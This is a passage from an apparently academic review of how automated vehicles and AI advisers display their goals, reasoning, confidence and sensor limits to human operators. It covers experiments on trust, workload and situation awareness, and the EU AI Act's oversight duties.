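Nobody could read the whole table while driving, and researchers disagree about when people should get such information. Endsley's argument starts from systems that learn, which she noted in 2019 might be updated by their makers monthly, weekly or even daily. She concluded that you "can't just train once and be done". *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) adds that users may not notice that the system has changed. A live display can show the system's current abilities in the current conditions, regardless of what the user learned earlier.

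Christopher Miller, who studies how people delegate work to machines, points out that organisations often bring in automation because people are too busy, and that following a machine's explanations of itself takes operators' attention away from something else. He proposes moving much of this information to quieter times, during training and planning beforehand and debriefing afterwards. In one of his examples, the agreed plan is for a reconnaissance craft to spend an hour flying to an area and an hour searching it, and then to stay if it has found a target. Forty-five minutes in, its supervisor knows roughly where it is, why it is there and what it will do next without receiving any messages, so the craft needs to report only departures from the plan.

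Miller's evidence comes largely from human teams. He cites a meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, covering 46 samples and 2,136 people, in which debriefing improved performance by about 25% on average. He concedes that plans go wrong and that a supervisor who hears nothing will not know when one has. This is a serious limitation in fog, because a briefing cannot tell the driver that the camera lost its view ten seconds ago, and a car that has not detected the problem will not report a departure from the plan. A private motorist also has nobody to hold the briefing.

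Endsley's case has a similar weakness, because a live display can show only what the system can establish about itself. For example, the lidar monitor TRIM, when set to catch nearly every miss, would have warned the driver on about four frames in five.

The two positions are closer than they seem. The Air Force report recommends joint training that covers situations outside the operating envelope, so that people learn the signs that a system is nearing its limits. In 2023 Endsley asked for refresher training as systems change, and accepted that people making decisions in real time often have no time for complex explanations. The remaining dispute is over how much to show a busy person while the system is running. The last column of the table suggests teaching people what a sensor can and cannot detect, telling them about an update before the next trip, and using the live display for whatever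 can change within seconds.

Experiments give each side some support. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 US Army aviators perform four simulated tasks at once while software took over tasks based on a model of their workload. Each aviator worked with and without a display of the automation's state and reasons, and with both voluntary and system-forced handovers. The display increased their workload, made their multitasking less efficient, and worsened their comprehension and projection. The researchers recommend leaving such information off by default and offering it selectively or on demand.

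This supports Miller on explanations of who is doing what and why. It is weaker evidence about sensor health, which the display did not cover. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) is closer to the fog problem, because it tested a display of the information an AI planner had used to generate routes. This display also increased workload, but it made people less prone to over-rely on the planner and improved the team's performance when the planner was unreliable.

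Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but that letting them choose the level of transparency, and so get information on demand, worked no better than fixing it. One possible reason is that people have to know they are missing something before they ask for it. The driver in the fog, who thinks all is well, has no reason to press the button. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own situation awareness corresponded very poorly to objective measures.

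### Showing the limits of the road

Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed ecological interface design around 1990 for places such as power plants, where the worst accidents tend to be ones that neither designers nor operators had anticipated. A display built around expected faults is little help in such an accident. But physical laws still hold, and a display can show operators what actions those laws still allow.

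The approach has three principles, each matched to a way of working:

1. For practised, physical control, let people act directly on what the display shows.
2. For familiar situations with a known response, give each constraint in the work its own consistent visual cue.
3. For unfamiliar problems, show the work at several levels, from its overall purpose down to the physical parts, so that people can reason about what has gone wrong.

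In the car, such a display might draw the stopping distance as a bar along the road ahead, with a second bar for how far the camera can see. When the stopping bar is longer, the car is going too fast. The driver can see this without reading the software's reasons, whether fog, spray or a dirty lens is limiting the camera's view. Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee later built a cruise-control display on ecological principles.

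Ecological design is strongest where physics sets the limits. Braking distance follows known laws, but no comparable law predicts when a neural network will mistake a giraffe for a horse, so a designer has no boundary to draw. The display can show the driver what a camera's range means for stopping, but it depends on an accurate measure of that range. If the car overestimates how far its camera can see, the second bar will be too long, and a clear picture may make the error more convincing.

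### Norman's case for better feedback

Donald Norman argued in *The "Problem" with Automation* (1990) that poor feedback caused the accidents people blamed on too much automation. One of his cases is a China Airlines Boeing 747 whose outer right engine slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated for the pull to the right until it reached its limit, and the aircraft then rolled and dived more than 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it. Norman thought a human first officer doing the same job would probably have mentioned that the aircraft needed more and more correction.

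He concluded that automation was at an awkward, intermediate stage. It could take over control in normal conditions, but it could not handle every abnormality or keep up the kind of commentary people give one another. He thought designers should make it either less or more intelligent.

The argument applies in part to the fog case, because early feedback about a gradual loss of camera range would be more useful than an alarm just before impact. But it assumes that the system can detect the problem. The autopilot's growing correction was measurable, while a camera system that does not recognise fog has no equivalent measure to show the operator. The National Academies say that systems unable to recognise their own limits need particular attention.

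Endsley attributes out-of-the-loop accidents to a combination of poor displays, lapses of vigilance and loss of mental engagement, so she would also reject the idea that feedback is the whole problem. Even a well-designed display may fail if the driver has come to rely on the car and is looking elsewhere. She therefore also wants people to keep a meaningful part of the work. Her account seems more complete for driving, where automation can run for hours without needing help. Norman's account still explains why so many attentive operators lacked useful information.

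### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, turns some of these needs into legal duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in areas such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. Article 13 deals mainly with documents. A provider, usually the company that develops the system, must make it transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output, and must supply clear instructions. These have to state:

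- the system's intended purpose and expected accuracy
- known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks
- the measures for human oversight
- necessary maintenance, including software updates
- changes to the system that the provider had already planned when it was first assessed

Article 14 requires the provider to deliver the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limits, monitor its operation and detect anomalies. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware that they may over-rely on it, override it and stop it.

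Most of these duties were originally due to take effect in August 2026. An amending law, reported in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 13 covers the rows in the camera and radar table on what a sensor can and cannot register fairly well. A sensor's present health would have to come under Article 14's general duty to make monitoring possible, which does not prescribe any particular display. Neither article expressly requires the provider to tell the overseer which inputs the system is ignoring at a given moment. These articles would not apply directly to the car in the fog, because the Act leaves cars and civil aircraft largely to their own safety legislation, though the European Commission must take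 the Act's requirements into account when it writes certain rules under those laws.

### What task analysis cannot show

The lists agree with one another more than independent studies would, because many of them share an author. Endsley was the Air Force's chief scientist when it published the 2015 report, chaired the National Academies committee, and helped develop the four-part account of uncertainty. The Academies' list therefore adds less support to the Air Force's than a list drawn up by different people would. The committee also built its table by picking out key points from earlier publications, not by testing which items helped.

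Interviews also have limits, because experienced operators describe decisions they have already faced. The driver in the example, who has used the car safely in rain and darkness, might never mention fog. An engineer could fill that gap, but the Air Force report says that even developers often do not fully understand how a learning system will behave, so there may be no expert to ask about novel conditions.

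A list of what operators need to know also does little to show which items matter most. Each item can be useful for some decision, but a driver with three seconds might take in only one. The National Academies found that studies of transparency varied widely in what they displayed, and called for research into which information is most valuable in real time. They also left open how much situation awareness people and AI systems need to share.

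A task analysis also cannot establish that people will notice an item of information, believe it or act on it. Endsley recommends testing the person and the system together in realistic conditions, and repeating the tests with human users before each changed version goes into service.

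## Experiments on displaying goals, reasoning and predictions

Many experiments on displaying an automated system's goals, reasoning and predictions follow the transparency model that Jessie Chen and her colleagues developed at the US Army Research Laboratory. Volunteers typically supervise simulated robots or unmanned vehicles while researchers add information to the screen one layer at a time.

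### What each level puts on the screen

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) divided the information into three levels, modelled on Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection. Level 1 covers the machine's current state, its goals and what it proposes to do. Level 2 adds its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 adds its predictions, including the likely consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty in both.

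*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes the display of the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. At level 1, the screen shows the robot's location, goal and remaining resources, and its estimate of what its surroundings and human teammates are doing. At level 2, an icon shows the main reason for the robot's current action, such as saving time. Level 3 adds predictions of how long the robot will take and what resources it will use.

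A fourth version of the screen also shows uncertainty. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) explains the symbols. One red block means that the robot expects to use few resources, and three mean that it expects severe use. A solid block followed by a half-transparent one means that the robot expects low use, but it could be moderate. A large, faint halo around a hazard means that its exact position is uncertain.

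For the car in the fog, the three levels might read "holding 70 mph", "no vehicle detected ahead" and "no braking expected". The driver would not learn from any of these that the camera could detect very little in the fog.

Chen and colleagues did not intend each level to depend on the ones below it, since an operator can use a prediction without knowing the reasoning behind it. They suggested that the proposed action and its expected result might be enough in an emergency. They also did not expect transparency always to increase trust, since an operator who learns that a system is unreliable should trust it less.

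The 2018 paper extends the model to include information passing from the operator to the machine as well as back. The squad robot's screen is a first step toward this two-way exchange, because a soldier can see from it that the robot has wrongly identified what the squad is doing. In the version the researchers tested, though, the soldier could not correct the robot.

### Freezing the simulation

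Anthony Selkowitz and colleagues tested the squad robot's screens with Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, a freeze-probe method in which researchers pause a simulation to question the operator about the situation. They usually blank the displays during each pause, and they score the answers against the simulation's record of that moment.

Each participant used all four screens, in varying order, while watching the virtual surroundings for threats. When the robot met an obstacle, the simulation paused and the participant answered questions about the robot's status, reasons and predicted outcomes.

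The choice of screen made no difference to people's answers about the robot's status. They answered questions about predicted outcomes better with the level 3 screen than with either of the simpler ones. The results on the robot's reasons are harder to explain. People understood the reasons better when the screen showed reasons and predictions than when it showed reasons alone. But Bhaskara reports no other differences on these questions, so people did not reliably understand the reasons better with the screen that showed them than with the one that left them out. Perhaps a motive such as "saving time" means little until the operator can also see how much time is at stake. The effect was small, with the choice of screen accounting for about 6% of the variation in scores. Adding uncertainty to the display brought no further improvement.

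The result on predictions involves some circularity, because people can more easily answer a question about the robot's expected resource use when their screen has just displayed it. A better score shows that they read and remembered the screen, but not that they would have noticed a wrong prediction. The method can also understate the value of a good display, because an operator may sensibly look up a detail when needed instead of memorizing it.

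### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Other experiments measure reliance directly, by giving people an adviser that is sometimes wrong. Chen and colleagues score the responses using signal detection theory. Accepting correct advice is a hit, and refusing it is a miss. Refusing wrong advice is a correct rejection, and accepting it is a false alarm. Researchers have to report both hits and correct rejections, because someone who accepts all advice will have a perfect hit rate but never catch an error.

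The best-known experiment is by Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. College students directed a mixed team of unmanned vehicles through a series of missions. Before each mission, they monitored the vehicles and received four intelligence messages, two of which mattered. A software agent then recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as its second choice. The student chose between them by weighing the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities against what the commander wanted.

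Every student worked with three displays. The simplest showed only the plans, in phrases such as "A1 sector search on friendly boat". The second added the agent's reasoning, as text and as a wheel whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The third added uncertainty, with transparent wedges and vehicle icons and notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

According to the paper's figures, quoted by the National Academies, adding reasoning raised correct use of the agent by 11% and correct rejection by 12%, and adding uncertainty then raised them by 2% and 14%. These are percentage points, as the rates Bhaskara gives for the second and third displays show. In the table, the rates for the simplest display were calculated by subtracting the gains, and the last column from the rejection rates.

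| Display | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 45% |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 33% |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 19% |

Students who saw only the agent's plans accepted almost half of its bad advice. Seeing its reasoning helped them both accept good advice and reject bad advice, while the uncertainty notes helped almost entirely with rejecting bad advice. Mercado and colleagues found no difference between the displays in decision time or rated workload. The students trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest display than with the simplest.

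These gains are large, but the experiment's design favored the display. Although the agent's recommendations were sometimes wrong, the information supporting them was always accurate, so students could use it to spot the agent's errors. A car driving in fog would base both its decision and its explanation on the same poor camera images, so the explanation could be wrong too.

### Results that differ

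Stowers and colleagues used a similar agent but moved its reasoning and predictions into a separate area below the map. They also separated predictions from uncertainty, which Mercado's top level had combined. An early evaluation, *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), found that performance improved when the screen showed uncertainty, but that people seemed to find the interface less usable. Bhaskara points out that the published report left out the statistics needed to tell whether these differences were reliable.

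*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that in their later replication, performance was again highest with the fullest display. But this time people took significantly longer to respond as the display grew, presumably because they were reading it. No group saw the plans without any reasoning, so the replication can't confirm Mercado's finding that reasoning helps.

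An experiment by Julia Wright and colleagues shows most clearly that extra information can do harm. Participants guided a convoy through a simulated town while an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. One group saw only "Change to convoy path recommended". A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog. A third saw the reason and the age of the report, such as one hour.

Participants who saw the agent's reason wrongly accepted fewer recommendations than those who saw no reason. Adding the age of the fog report largely undid this benefit. This is surprising, since a report's age is relevant to whether the fog is still there. But participants had no good way to judge how much weight to give an hour-old report, and the researchers think this ambiguity led them to defer to the agent. The group that performed best also reported the least trust, so higher trust ratings don't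 necessarily mean that people rely on the agent more appropriately.

In a second RoboLeader experiment, all participants received information about both the original route and the alternative. Giving the reason no longer helped participants overall, and those who described themselves as prone to complacency did worse than the others when shown the reason. Explanations may be most useful when they contain information operators can't already see.

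### One level, several kinds of information

These experiments are hard to compare because the researchers put different things on the screen at what was nominally the same step.

| Experiment | Starting display | First addition | Further additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado | Two plans | Reasoning | Uncertainty, which the 2018 paper describes as part of a wider set of predictions |
| Selkowitz | Status, goal and surroundings | Main motive | Predicted time and resource use, then uncertainty |
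| Stowers | Plans with reasoning | Predicted success of each plan | Uncertainty, with the assumption the agent made to deal with it |
| Wright | Recommended change of route | Reason for it | Age of the report |

Even a single step can change more than one thing. From Stowers's uncertainty notes, people learned both that the length of a search was uncertain and that the agent had assumed it would be short. If performance improves, either piece of information could be responsible. The assumption may well be more useful, because an operator who knows the search will take longer can act on that knowledge. Mercado's later displays added graphics as well as words, so both the format and the content changed.

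The levels also overlap. In the 2018 paper, the level 1 screen includes the strongest current influence on the squad robot's reasoning, though this seems to belong to level 2 by the model's own definitions.

These experiments also added layers in a fixed order, so none of them tested predictions without reasoning. Chen and colleagues had proposed that combination for emergencies, and it is the one a driver with a few seconds to act would most likely need. Researchers could test it by switching each kind of information on and off independently, but four kinds make 16 different displays. Testing that many is expensive, which probably explains why most teams add layers instead.

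### What the reviews add

Published reviews mostly favour transparency. The National Academies report that Wickens and colleagues (2022) reviewed 15 studies and found significant support for transparency as a remedy for out-of-the-loop problems. Two later overviews are a meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, and a systematic review of safety-critical work by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024), *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), such reviews indicate that transparency can go with more accurate use of automation, without longer decision times or higher rated workload.

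Rajabiyazdi is more doubtful. She could not conclude from a meta-analysis of ten studies that transparency improves task performance on average. It may still have an effect, since an average from a few studies with scattered results can be very uncertain. Her caution seems right, though, because a designer can't use an average that mixes reasons, predictions and the age of a fog report to decide which of them to display.

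In a 2024 experiment, 131 undergraduates each chose between two unmanned vehicles on 200 missions. The better choice depended on each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot it, how much each of these mattered for the mission, and conditions such as rain. A software adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, the screen also showed how the adviser had calculated its recommendation and how the conditions would affect each vehicle. With this added information, the students used the advice more accurately, made correct decisions faster and rated the work as easier. Labelling each recommendation with the adviser's confidence had no overall benefit.

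In earlier experiments with similar tasks, transparency had the unwelcome side effect of making people more likely to agree with advice. In those by Tatasciore and colleagues, most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from accepting correct advice. Bhaskara and colleagues found in 2021 that transparency made people worse at telling good advice from bad and less likely to reject wrong advice. Mercado found the reverse, with the biggest gain in rejecting bad advice.

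A good total score can hide users' readiness to accept wrong advice. In a hypothetical example, an adviser is right on 75 missions out of 100. At first, its users accept 80% of the correct advice and reject 60% of the wrong advice, so they choose correctly on 75 missions. A new display raises acceptance of correct advice to 90% but cuts rejection of wrong advice to 50%. Users now choose correctly on 80 missions, although they catch fewer of the adviser's errors. This can happen more easily when errors are rare, as a car's serious errors are.

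### Showing what the adviser is working from

In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh showed people the conditions that the AI's judgement depended on and let them form their own view first, so they did not have to explain the algorithm.

Participants recruited online played a commander orbiting Mars who had to approve or abort a probe's landing. One group saw no information about the conditions. A second saw the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. A third saw the same screens and had to answer a question about each. All participants then studied six charts of the proposed landing path and made a decision. Afterward they saw the verdict of the AI, which was a script with fixed answers, and could change their decision.

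The first study had 90 participants and an AI that was always right. Before hearing the AI's verdict, participants who saw the conditions agreed with it 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 60% to 85% for those who did not. After hearing the verdict, all the groups agreed with it about 90% of the time. Final decisions alone would not have shown the benefit of the extra information, because participants could do just as well by following the AI.

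In the second study, with another 90 people, the researchers made the AI wrong 40% of the time, always in one kind of weather. Seeing the conditions made no statistically significant difference to how often people agreed with the AI overall, but people who saw them were clearly less likely to agree when it was wrong. Even the best-informed group still agreed with the AI around 40% of the time when it was wrong.

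Agreement rates split by whether the AI was right are much more informative than the overall agreement rate. Srivastava and colleagues treat 60% agreement as ideal in the second study because the AI was right 60% of the time. But a person who agreed with the AI on a random six missions out of ten would make the right decision only 52% of the time.

The claim in the paper's abstract that the technique accurately calibrated people's trust goes further than the results, because seeing the conditions had no significant effect on trust ratings in the second study. The comparison also favoured the informed groups, because the AI failed in particular weather and only those groups could see the weather. Still, that is a fair model of the driver in the fog, who can see the weather but does not know that the car fails in it.

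### The dispute over workload

Chen and colleagues expected transparency to increase workload, because operators would have more to read. Most of the experiments based on their model have not found this. Mercado, Selkowitz, Stowers and Wright all found no reliable difference in rated workload. Most of them used NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire that covers factors including mental demand, effort and frustration. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) concluded that transparency can bring benefits without increasing workload.

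Other experiments, however, found that these displays increased workload. In both Mars studies, people who saw the conditions reported more effort and mental demand. Vogl and colleagues' display for army aviators also increased workload, and the National Academies cite a 2019 study in which uncertainty displays did too.

Much of the conflict probably arises because the extra information saved people work in some experiments but not in others. In the 2024 vehicle task, people with the basic display had to work out how rain would affect each vehicle's time and fuel. The fuller display did part of that work, so it makes sense that people found the task easier. Chen and colleagues had already suggested that a system could offset the extra reading by calculating the chances of success for the operator. In the Mars experiment, however, the extra screens gave people another judgement to make. The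 aviators' display explained what the automation was doing while they were attending to four tasks.

If this is right, whether transparency raises workload depends on what the display shows. A bar comparing the car's stopping distance with its camera's range would spare the driver some mental arithmetic, while a running commentary on why the car was keeping to its lane would give the driver more to read.

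Workload ratings can also mislead, because people who ignore an addition to the screen will report no extra effort. Mercado's students must have used the extra information, because their decisions improved, but where a study finds no change in either workload or performance, participants may not have read the display. Stowers's participants slowed down, and in one of two earlier route-planning experiments, Wright's participants spent longer at each checkpoint when the display showed more information. The Mars task had no time limit. In 2017 Bhaskara called for tests of whether transparency still helps under time pressure, the condition that matters most to a driver approaching stopped traffic.

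### Effects on the operator's mental model

The case for transparency assumes that the display gives the operator an accurate mental model, which leads to calibrated reliance and then to better performance. Bhaskara noted that the early experiments had mostly tested the last of these effects. Of the five studies she reviewed, only Selkowitz's measured situation awareness, and none measured whether people's mental models had improved.

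An operator can do well by reading the answer off the screen each time without learning anything lasting about the machine. Researchers could test for lasting learning by taking the display away after practice, or changing the conditions, and asking people to predict what the system would do. Srivastava and colleagues argue that their informed participants had a better mental model of the AI, but they inferred this from the participants' choices. Someone who saw a dust storm and decided to abort could have rejected the AI's advice on that mission without learning that storms made the AI fail.

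## Experiments on displaying sensor limits and uncertainty

A driver can know what a car is about to do without knowing that its cameras no longer detect the road. Researchers have therefore tested displays that give drivers information about the car's sensing. Some show the system's physical limits, some show its confidence as a symbol or number, and others mark the objects it has detected. Most tests used simulators or recorded video so that researchers could control how much the sensing degraded.

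### The limits of cruise control

Adaptive cruise control can let a car get too close to the one in front. In dense traffic, the car in front may brake harder than the system can, and in heavy rain, the radar may lose track of it, causing the system to speed up. Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, tested a display intended to reveal both problems.

Their display was a yellow shape on a small dashboard screen. Its position and size depended on the closing speed and on two times:

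Headway = distance ÷ own speed

Time to collision = distance ÷ (own speed − speed of the car in front)

A car travelling at 25 metres per second, 50 metres behind one travelling at 20, has a headway of 2 seconds and a time to collision of 10 seconds. As headway shortened, the shape moved down the screen. It grew taller as the time to collision fell and wider as the closing speed rose, so a dangerous approach appeared as a growing triangle like a "give way" sign. When the car in front pulled away, the triangle became a trapezoid.

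Dashed lines marked the system's target gap of 1.5 seconds and the point at which it was braking as hard as it could. The display showed radar trouble by fading the yellow to grey as the rain got heavier, rather than with a line. When the radar lost the car in front, the shape froze until the radar recovered, then jumped to its new position.

Twenty-four drivers each made four 20-minute simulated drives, two of them with cruise control they could use as they chose. Each of these two could include up to 44 failures, lasting from half a second to about five seconds. In traffic, drivers with the display generally braked sooner and kept about the same following gap however severe the failure was. They had no collisions, while drivers without the display had five. They were also more likely to switch the system off before the failures reached their worst. Nobody had explained the dashed lines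 to them, so they presumably worked out the meaning by watching the shape.

Five collisions are very few, and one or two drivers may have had most of them. The display also did not significantly change the overall proportion of takeovers that Seppelt and Lee classed as safe.

In rain, Seppelt and Lee's display did not measurably improve drivers' responses to failures. Drivers could see the rain and accompanying fog, and tended not to use the cruise control. The system could fail only while it was on, so the researchers had just 46 braking responses to analyse. Seppelt and Lee also blamed their own design, because fading the display's shape to grey made it harder to notice when the shape froze, which was the clearest sign that the radar had lost the car in front.

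### One figure for confidence

Unlike the gap between two cars, uncertainty about a sensor has no obvious visual form, so designers have to invent a symbol for it. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) tested a simple drawing of an uncertain face that appeared among the instruments when a situation was unclear. Participants did other tasks while the car drove itself. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol were further from a collision than those who did not. They also had better situation awareness, knew more about the automation's fallibility and trusted it more.

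In 2013, Helldin and colleagues used a row of seven bars to display the car's uncertainty. Drivers who had the bars looked away from the road for longer than those without them, yet took over faster when they had to. They also trusted the car less.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a confidence display for a neural network that helps pilots detect and handle icing in flight. A pilot who knows only that such an aid is right, say, 80% of the time cannot tell whether it is wrong in a given case. The display showed the aid's current confidence and how it had changed over time. Pilots calibrated their trust better with this display than with only the aid's overall reliability to go on. The history may be useful in itself, because it lets pilots see confidence falling before it gets low.

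The experiment closest to the fog example is by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, in *Automation Transparency* (2019). A simulated car drove itself along a British motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes while each of 34 drivers searched for targets on a tablet. Fog reduced visibility in equal steps from about 1,006 metres to 91. One group also saw an animated heartbeat among the instruments, with the rate shown as a number. The rate followed a straight line:

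Beats per minute = 50 + 90 × (1,006 − visibility in metres) ÷ 915

The heart therefore beat at 50, 80, 110 or 140, and the screen flashed red for half a second whenever the rate rose.

Both groups could see the fog through the windscreen, but the drivers without the heartbeat gave similar trust ratings whether it was thick or thin, and did not significantly change how much they watched the road. The drivers with the heartbeat trusted the car less as visibility fell. In the thickest fog, they shifted about 22 percentage points of their looking time from the tablet to the road. They also answered more questions correctly when the researchers paused the simulation to test their situation awareness.

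Near the end, the car was seven seconds from hitting a stopped vehicle when it asked the driver to take over, and another car was passing on the right. Drivers with the heartbeat reacted in 2.1 seconds and the others in 2.4, which was not a reliable difference. But the drivers with the heartbeat swerved less sharply, and at the closest point they were 2.8 seconds from a collision, compared with 1.6 for the others. They had already been watching the road, so they probably knew better where the other cars were.

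The display also had drawbacks. Drivers who used it spent about 12% of their time looking at it before the takeover, completed fewer search tasks even in clear air, and reported more effort. They particularly disliked having to keep checking it. Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would keep up that effort during long-term use of a car that was driving safely.

The test was also easier for the driver than a real failure might be. At 70 mph, a car covers about 219 metres in seven seconds, so the request came while the stopped vehicle was still hidden in the fog. A car with blinded cameras might not issue a request at all.

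### Detections drawn over the road

Other displays show what the car has recognised. In semantic segmentation, a neural network assigns each pixel of a camera image to a class, such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian". In *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021) coloured the road scene by class, as an augmented-reality windscreen might. The colouring improved situation awareness but did not change trust or mental load.

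Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) tested a similar overlay in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*. Fifty people in the United States watched six eight-minute videos of city driving in Germany, one each morning and evening for three days. The overlay coloured vehicles blue, pedestrians and cyclists red, and traffic signs yellow. An icon above each pedestrian showed whether the software expected that person to cross.

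The colours and icons came from working neural networks and included real mistakes. A viewer might see a cyclist labelled as a pedestrian, or a person with no colour. The overlay gave no confidence figures, so people had to judge the system's reliability from its visible errors.

Average trust rose from 3.4 on the first day to 3.9 on the third, on a five-point scale. Participants also felt safer, but their mental workload and self-rated situation awareness did not change. Every participant saw the overlay and watched the videos in the same order, so trust could have risen simply because they got used to the ride. The rise is hard to interpret as better calibration, because the networks did not become more accurate over the three days. Participants also largely agreed that the car recognised all vehicles perfectly in every situation, with average ratings of 5.7 to 5.8 out of 7.

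*Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations*, by Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), also reports signs of overtrust. Participants liked the prediction overlays least. When they disliked a visualisation, they also judged the car's abilities to be worse, so their ratings of the car may partly reflect their opinion of the graphics.

Extra detail about predictions can also increase cognitive load. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026), a three-day study of 74 people, describes earlier work in which showing the car's own planned path increased trust, but showing the predicted paths of other road users increased cognitive load.

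These overlays have a more basic weakness in fog. On a clear street, a driver can see when the overlay has failed to colour a pedestrian red. If neither the driver nor the camera can see the pedestrian, the display looks the same as it would for an empty road. Jansen and colleagues cite work by Woide and colleagues in which a display of detected vehicles built trust only when people could check it against what they saw.

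People who control vehicles or robots from a distance have even less chance to check. In the two experiments in *How different levels of semantic segmentation affect human perception of driving scenes*, viewers who saw only selected types of object in colour usually did as well as those with a realistic view, and sometimes better. Such a display may help remote operators cope with cluttered scenes. But a remote operator who sees only the software's detections cannot find an object that the software missed, so the display should keep the raw camera image or lidar points available. If augmented-reality glasses drew a robot's lidar points over the room, an operator standing nearby might also notice a chair with no points on it.

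### The same fog on three displays

In the earlier fog scene, a car is travelling at 70 mph with a camera range of 60 metres, and its radar has picked up an unidentified echo at 120 metres. Another car is now 40 metres ahead in the next lane. A fallen motorbike lies in the first car's lane, beyond the camera's range, and neither sensor has detected it.

The table shows how three kinds of display might present this scene. The 38% chance of an obstacle comes from the earlier example, and the other confidence figures are invented.

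| Display | What the driver sees | How the car gets it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall figure | "Confidence 40%" | It combines estimates for several tasks | The reason, and where the danger is |
| A figure for each object | "Car 97%" in the next lane; "obstacle 38%" at the echo | It scores each item on its object list | The motorbike, which is not on the list |
| A status for each sensor | "Camera: 60 metres. Radar: normal" | It checks image quality and radar returns | Whether anything is ahead |

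An overall confidence figure depends heavily on how the designers calculate it. Suppose the car's confidence is 99% for keeping its lane, 95% for tracking moving vehicles and 40% for detecting a stopped one. The lowest figure is 40%, and multiplying all three gives 38%. The average is 78%, which sounds tolerable but hides the one weakness that matters here, detecting a stopped vehicle.

A driver can take in an overall figure at a glance. This type of display also has the best experimental support for takeovers, since the face, the bars and the heartbeat were all examples of it. The experiments suggest that it can make a driver look up, but it does not show where to look.

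Confidence figures for each object can help the driver decide what to do about the echo, especially if the display includes doubtful detections. In a test of a touch-based driving aid, people performed better when it passed on uncertain information than when it reported only information above a set confidence level. But because the motorbike gets no figure, the "97%" on the nearby car could make the whole picture look more reliable than it is.

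Of the three, only the sensor status gives the driver a reason to worry about unseen objects. Most drivers won't compare the camera's range with their stopping distance unless prompted, so the status would work better alongside the two bars described earlier. "Radar: normal" also leaves out the echoes that the software ignores.

Dividing up the uncertainty also has drawbacks. In *Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) showed drivers separate uncertainties for several of the car's functions. The effect on takeovers depended on driving experience, and less experienced drivers benefited most. In interviews, drivers described the extra workload as a major obstacle. A panel with a reading for every sensor would probably have the same problem, although the study tested functions rather than individual sensors.

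The three displays could work together. A drop in the overall figure could alert the driver, a single line could then identify the failing sensor and give its range, and a marker could appear only on an object the car could not identify. The format would also need testing. The National Academies cite an experiment by Endsley and Kiris in which the way a system presented its confidence significantly affected how long people took to decide.

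### Why trust and workload results differ

The uncertain face raised trust and the seven bars lowered it, though both improved takeovers. Jansen and colleagues suggest that the bars may have lowered trust because they gave no reason for the uncertainty, but the face gave no reason either. Another possible explanation is that the face appeared only when something was unclear, so its absence reassured drivers, while the permanent bars kept reminding them that the car could fail. Jansen and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment by Peintner and colleagues in which both bars and percentages reduced trust and made people slower to interact with the system.

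Average trust is a poor measure of a display's success. The National Academies list the heartbeat experiment among those in which uncertainty information improved trust, and it did in the sense that drivers' trust varied more closely with the fog. Drivers with the heartbeat display did not trust the car significantly more in clear air, and averaging trust over the whole journey would have hidden the change.

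Trust can also lag behind conditions. In Seppelt and Lee's study, drivers used cruise control less while rain or traffic was easing than while it was getting worse, even when failures were equally severe. An operator who has just seen a system fail may need more than an improved confidence figure before using it again.

The two driving studies that measured workload most closely seem to conflict. Kunze's heartbeat display made the work more effortful, but Seppelt and Lee's shape display seemed to free up attention. In the rain drives, people with the shape display answered spoken questions about restaurants in 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 seconds for people without it, and were no less accurate. The difference in the traffic drives was similar but less certain.

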